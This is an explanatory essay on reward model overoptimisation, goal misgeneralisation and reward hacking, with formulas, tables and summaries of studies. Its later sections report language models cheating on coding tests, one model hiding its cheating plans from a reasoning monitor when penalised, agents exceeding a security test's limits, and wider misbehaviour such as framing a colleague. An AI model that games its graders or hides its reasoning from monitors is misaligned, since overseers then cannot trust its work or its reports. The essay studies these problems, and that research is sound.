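With a learned reward model, the damage usually depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's responses.

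The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL,

and KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the starting one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss.

The peak is where the slope, α − β ln d − β, equals zero:

d* = e^(α/β − 1).

At the peak the gold score is βd*. It returns to its starting level when d = e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times d*. The KL divergence at that point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The table shows the curve for two made-up proxies with α = 1.

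| KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.5 | Gold score, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 55 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 148 | −3.05 | 0 |

A slightly better proxy therefore allows much more optimisation. In the experiments, larger proxy models had a smaller β and the same α. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

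Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. For this method the curve is d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same gain, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods.

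A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, as ending training early would have done, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Policy size also mattered little, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence.

Random noise in the proxy doesn't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance. Selecting responses whose proxy score is 1 higher then raises the gold score by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 on average. The average gold score rises less than the proxy score, but it never falls. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must follow some other pattern, such as being largest for unusual responses that the starting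 model rarely writes.

### What later measurements added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve for direct preference optimization and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, Gao's formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

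Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. They prove that M comparisons and a KL budget of K can raise the average reward by at most

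σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of N normal draws is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. If p is 0.01 and K is large, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and three million allow 4.7. The useful KL budget also grows slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data. A designer who optimises beyond that gains nothing in this model and risks a loss in practice.

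Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and ten data sizes between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each size, they took the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. With a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results clearly rule out steady growth with more data, but they don't clearly separate √(ln M) from ln M, which explained 99.0% and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better.

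These experiments selected or reweighted up to 8,192 existing responses to each prompt, so they reached a KL divergence of only about 8. They did not train a policy, and a model supplied all the preferences. It is still unclear how far the rule holds for full reinforcement learning on human judgements.

### Does a wrong objective lead to catastrophe?

A falling gold score means worse answers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent would produce far worse results. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them, and an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy under a fixed proxy.

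The paper compares two baselines. One is a useless but harmless agent that acts without any knowledge, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The other is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective and may rearrange the world to achieve it. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V† between the two baselines.

The main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the intended reward for the agent to stay above the threshold:

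information ≥ (1/a) × D(V†, v).

Here v is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with success probabilities V† and v. The number a is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the chosen outcome may be impossible, so the proxy must specify a long list of safe alternatives.

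The bound depends entirely on these inputs. With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to collect from human comparisons, but a reward model built from a language model also gets information about human preferences from the language model's training text.

Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula measures the bits needed to find a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than those needed to describe it in full, since most of a terabyte of grid logs has no bearing on whether the power stayed on.

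The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other, so a person's approval of one day without a blackout gives no information about the next. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same reward, and argues that the bound stays large if the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running" doesn't meet this condition. A capable agent could reach some outcome in it almost every time, so a would be close to 1 and the list would be short. How much the danger grows with capability therefore depends on how well preferences generalise, which the paper leaves to future work.

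Another theorem shows that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy combined with a limited amount of optimisation does better than the harmless baseline. The limit has the same form as the KL penalty in language-model training, and the predicted rise and fall resembles Gao's curve. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so a designer can't use it to determine whether a particular proxy is safe or when to stop optimising.

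The proofs by Marklund and colleagues need independent rewards and a perfect optimiser, so their claim that the results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces is too broad. They acknowledge that companies usually stop training early and deploy models with fixed parameters, and that such models don't explicitly optimise an objective during use. They also describe most known cases of reward hacking as benign. The paper is most useful for identifying what makes the problem worse, namely an objective fixed in advance, a very capable optimiser and preferences that generalise poorly.

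### Reward hacking in frontier models

The most capable language models now exploit scoring rules often enough to disrupt attempts to measure their abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes as the company's new flagship. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

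The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The trade magazine R&D World gives the three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Discarding the attempts produced such a wide interval because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. A training run that used the third rule as its reward would reinforce the cheating. METR tested a finished model, so we can't tell from the test which rewards led it to cheat.

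In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem, then trained them on coding tasks from the company's real training environments. Training rewarded these tricks, and models that learned them also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, in ways that had not been rewarded.

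In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one version, the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the tricks. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings in the first version, but only the two Olmo models did in the second.

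The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. After document training, the Olmo runs that learned to cheat misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases on average across the tests. Most of this came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague, with rates between 15% and 65%. Two of the four models had already become worse after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. The smaller Olmo model also came to misbehave more in a control run where cheating was impossible, so its high rate is weaker evidence that cheating led to the misbehaviour. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, misbehaved less than before. Learning to cheat can therefore lead to other misbehaviour outside Anthropic's own systems, but it doesn't always.

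The instructions given during training strongly affect whether a model that learns to cheat misbehaves elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that wider misbehaviour rose when models began to cheat, and did not rise in runs that never learned to. But models whose training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. Teaching the same idea beforehand through artificial documents changed what the models claimed to believe but did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

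Inoculated and ordinary models both earned their reward by cheating but behaved differently afterwards. The reward function alone therefore doesn't determine what a model learns from being rewarded.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

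The reward function was correct throughout, since it rewarded only reaching the coin. But in every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" produced the same return, so no amount of training on those levels could have distinguished the two goals. Similarly, in a second experiment, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, because pursuing the two goals then produced different returns.

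More varied training works when the designer knows which goals to separate, which is easy with one coin and one wall. For a language model, the designer would have to guess which of many possible aims fit the training data equally well.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues that the common description of a reinforcement learning agent as wanting reward confuses the effect of reward on the agent with the agent's goal. In the REINFORCE update, for example, the reward only determines whether and how strongly training reinforces the action just taken. The policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input, predict it or represent it in any way.

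A model that earns 1 for each correct answer might aim to answer correctly or to satisfy the answer checker. As long as both aims lead to the same answers, the rewards do not favour either one. Turner adds that an agent is unlikely to have tried taking control of its own reward during training, so no update will have reinforced doing so. If it already cares about something else, it may even avoid the opportunity, as a person may refuse a drug they expect to enjoy.

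CoinRun fits this account, since the agent pursued neither the coin nor the reward. But it is weak evidence about language models, because their training data includes text about reinforcement learning, test suites and graders, while the CoinRun agent had no information that it was in training.

One reply to Turner is that some agents are designed to use reward as a target. A program that plans with a known reward function picks the option with the highest predicted return. If it predicted that changing its reward computation would raise the computed return, it would rate that plan highly unless the designer had excluded it. Turner's argument applies most directly to policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models.

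In 2022, Ajeya Cotra made a different objection that does apply to language models. Graders make some predictable mistakes, and a model that works out what the grader will accept can collect reward in those cases that a model only trying to do the task well would miss. Training then favours the model that reasons about the grader, and this reasoning is useful in every task that has one. This breaks the tie in the example above. The objection is strongest where graders are often wrong in ways that a policy can exploit, as Gupta and Joshi found for several kinds of verifier, and weak where the grader is nearly perfect.

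### Evidence that models reason about graders

Some models reason about their graders. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained on coding tasks sometimes wrote out plans to make the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised such plans, the model learned to leave them out of its written reasoning and kept cheating. In August 2026, METR investigated an incident in which AI agents exceeded the limits of a security test. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

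Other results look more like habit than planning. Golechha and colleagues observed models that tried to solve the problem honestly in their written reasoning and then submitted a trick anyway. One of the Olmo models cheated without mentioning it when trained on both the documents and the prompt. This was more common with a strong KL penalty. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised the trick. Turner's account would likewise describe the trick as an action that training had reinforced. But Baker's experiment shows that written reasoning is an unreliable record, so the model may have planned the trick without writing the plan down.

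Even clear reasoning about a grader doesn't show that reward is the model's final goal. A student may study the marking scheme to earn a qualification, to please a parent or because the exam is the task. In the coding experiments, passing the tests and receiving the reward always occurred together, as with the coin and the right-hand wall. To separate them, researchers would need some tasks in which the tests pass but the model has good reason to expect no reward, and others in which it expects a reward for something that no test measures. A model that followed the expected reward in both kinds of task would be strong evidence against Turner's view. If it kept trying to pass the tests, that would suggest it had learned to pass tests rather than to seek reward.
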